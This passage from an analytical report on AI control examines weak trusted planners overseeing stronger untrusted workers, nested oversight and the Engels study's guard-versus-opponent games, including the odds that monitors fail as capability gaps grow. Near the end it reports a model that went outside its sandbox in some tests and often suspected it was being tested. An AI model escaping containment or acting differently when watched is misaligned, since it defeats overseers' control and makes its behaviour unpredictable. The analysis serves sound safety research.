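- In code review, the guard decides whether someone has deliberately altered a program.
- In a role-play, the guard monitors a fictional AI system and tries to keep it contained.

More capable models were better guards in all four settings, but the effect of capability on opponents varied. In debate and the role-play, stronger opponents did hardly any better than weak ones. In Mafia, opponents improved with capability, but more slowly than guards did. In code review, they improved faster than guards, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working program.

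These slopes matter more than any single win rate. If guards gain more from general ability than opponents do, a developer can keep up by using better guards. In a task like the code review, though, equal increases in general ability favour the side under supervision.

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. This is one way a developer might raise the level of the planner over time. When both sides gain equally from general ability, their formula amounts to:

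chance that every step succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((a + g/n)/400))^n

Here g is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of steps, and a is the opponent's Elo advantage over a guard of equal general ability. Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only if the task favours guards over equally capable opponents. Suppose the gap is 400 points and guards beat equally capable opponents 91% of the time (a = −400). One step across the whole gap succeeds 50% of the time, two smaller steps 58%, and three 56%. If guards and equally capable opponents are evenly matched (a = 0), one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

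For a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Role-play | 9.4% |

None of the four estimates is encouraging at that capability gap. The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

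The estimates are also extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 Arena points, from 1103 to 1377. Engels and colleagues assumed that the steps in nested oversight don't affect one another. They told the models to play the opponent, so a planner whose workers are trying to do their jobs should do better than these figures suggest. But the games test only whether the weaker side can judge what it is shown, not whether it can divide the work and write briefs, where weak planners lost much of their performance.

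Ten models in the study have a clear match in Epoch's list, and comparing their scores suggests that 10 Arena points equal roughly one index point. On that basis, a gap of 400 Arena points is about 40 points on Epoch's index, and the models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned about 27. More recent experiments on weak judges cover much smaller gaps. Epoch has scored both models in three of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, and in those the judge was 3 to 5 index points below the model it judged.

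### Longer subtasks and fewer decisions

A developer can also make a weak planner's job easier by giving it fewer decisions to make. Suppose a project would take a skilled person 160 hours. With 4-hour subtasks, the planner has to make 40 decisions about what to accept and what to do next. If each decision is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or 45%. With 16-hour subtasks there are only 10 decisions, and the chance rises to 82%. In general:

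chance that every decision is right = (reliability per decision)^(project length / subtask length)

However, workers then act for four times as long between checks, and longer briefs tend to reveal more of the project. Both effects weaken the safety argument for short-horizon workers.

The 82% figure assumes that the 16-hour results the planner accepts are right as often as the 4-hour results it accepts. If only about 92% of the accepted 16-hour results were right, which could easily happen, longer subtasks would lose their advantage. Suppose a worker's chance of success halves with every 16 hours of work, so that it completes 84% of 4-hour subtasks correctly and 50% of 16-hour ones. The planner accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, and orders another attempt after each rejection. Then 98% of the accepted 4-hour results are right, but only 90% of the accepted 16-hour results.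 With the longer subtasks, the chance of an error-free project falls from 45% to 37%.

The table repeats this calculation for a stronger worker, whose chance of success halves only every 64 hours, and for a planner that misses more errors.

| Worker's chance halves every | Subtask length | Wrong results accepted | Accepted results that are right | Whole project right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 10% | 98.0% | 45% |
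| 16 hours | 16 hours | 10% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 64 hours | 4 hours | 10% | 99.5% | 83% |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 10% | 98.0% | 82% |
| 64 hours | 4 hours | 40% | 98.2% | 48% |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 40% | 92.6% | 46% |

A stronger worker nearly doubles the chance of success if the planner still catches as many of its errors. If the stronger worker's errors are also harder to see, as Zhou and colleagues found, most of that gain disappears.

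With the stronger worker, subtask length makes almost no difference to errors. A developer could keep subtasks short for safety, but the calculation leaves out the cost of running more sessions and the context that workers lose whenever the planner splits a job.

The model's assumption that every wrong decision is fatal is pessimistic. A planner that noticed and reversed half of its mistakes in time would have an effective reliability of 99% instead of 98%. Its chance of finishing would rise to 67% with 40 decisions and 90% with 10. However, the assumption that mistakes are independent may be too optimistic. A planner that misreads the purpose of a project, as in the example of the contaminated test set, will probably make several wrong decisions for the same reason.

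As projects get longer, a developer whose planner doesn't improve will tend to come under more pressure to give untrusted workers larger subtasks. If developers start giving AI systems projects eight times as long, in line with a year's growth in METR's time horizon, 4-hour subtasks would require 320 decisions. A planner that gets each decision right 98% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of getting them all right. To keep the number of decisions at 40, the developer would have to make each subtask 32 hours long.

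### A fixed limit of trust and a moving one

Whether the gap stays tolerable depends on how fast trusted models improve. Suppose developers can trust models only up to a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, which is GPT-5's score. This threshold is illustrative, since nobody has established a real one. Epoch's trend line for the frontier, when extrapolated, reaches 167 in mid-October 2026. If the frontier then rises by 15 points a year, the gap grows from 17 points to 47 in two years. If trusted models instead stay one year behind the frontier, the gap remains at about 15.

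| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap if trust stops at 150 | 17 | 32 | 47 |
| Gap if trust stays one year behind | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Delay at a recovered share of one half, if trust stops at 150 | 7 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Delay at a recovered share of one half, if trust stays one year behind | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The delays assume that performance rises in proportion to the index. If the trusted model's capability stays fixed, recovering a constant share of the gap isn't enough to keep pace with the frontier. To stay within six months of it, the pair would have to recover 56% of the gap now and 84% in two years, while planning became harder.

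At this pace, a four-month doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 5 index points. The strong models' horizon would therefore be about 11 times the planner's at the start and almost 700 times after two years. If trusted models stayed one year behind the strong ones, the ratio would stay at about 8. These ratios are very rough, but it is hard to see how a planner could make its own decisions about work that far beyond it. Within about eight months, the growing gap would also exceed the range that Engels and colleagues tested.

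The pair might still do better than the trusted model alone throughout, because its workers would keep improving. That comparison is therefore misleading. The pair's scores could rise every year while the pair fell further behind the frontier and the planner decided less and less.

Current measurements roughly support the assumed pace for public models. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the two-year gap would be 45 instead of 47. In an earlier analysis, it estimated a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before.

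Progress inside the companies may be faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this estimate rests partly on unreleased models and that the evidence for acceleration is weaker with public models alone.

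If the whole frontier moved at 1.9 times 15 points a year, the gap to a fixed line at 150 would reach about 74 points in two years. Staying one year behind the frontier would mean a gap of nearly 29 points instead of 15. There are good reasons to treat this as an upper scenario. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

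For trusted models to keep pace with untrusted ones, developers need ways to vouch for a model beyond showing that it is too weak to scheme. Nested oversight is one candidate, but its errors accumulate. If each promotion of a new trusted model had a 10% chance of being a mistake, the chance that every promotion was sound would fall below one half after seven promotions. Approving a new trusted model every year would also require finishing each round of checks within a year.

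Recent evidence on whether testing can keep up is mixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 went outside the limits of its computing environment in 3.1% of Anthropic's test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than recent earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If this trend continues, developers may need long records of ordinary use before they can trust a model, and the lag could grow well beyond a year.
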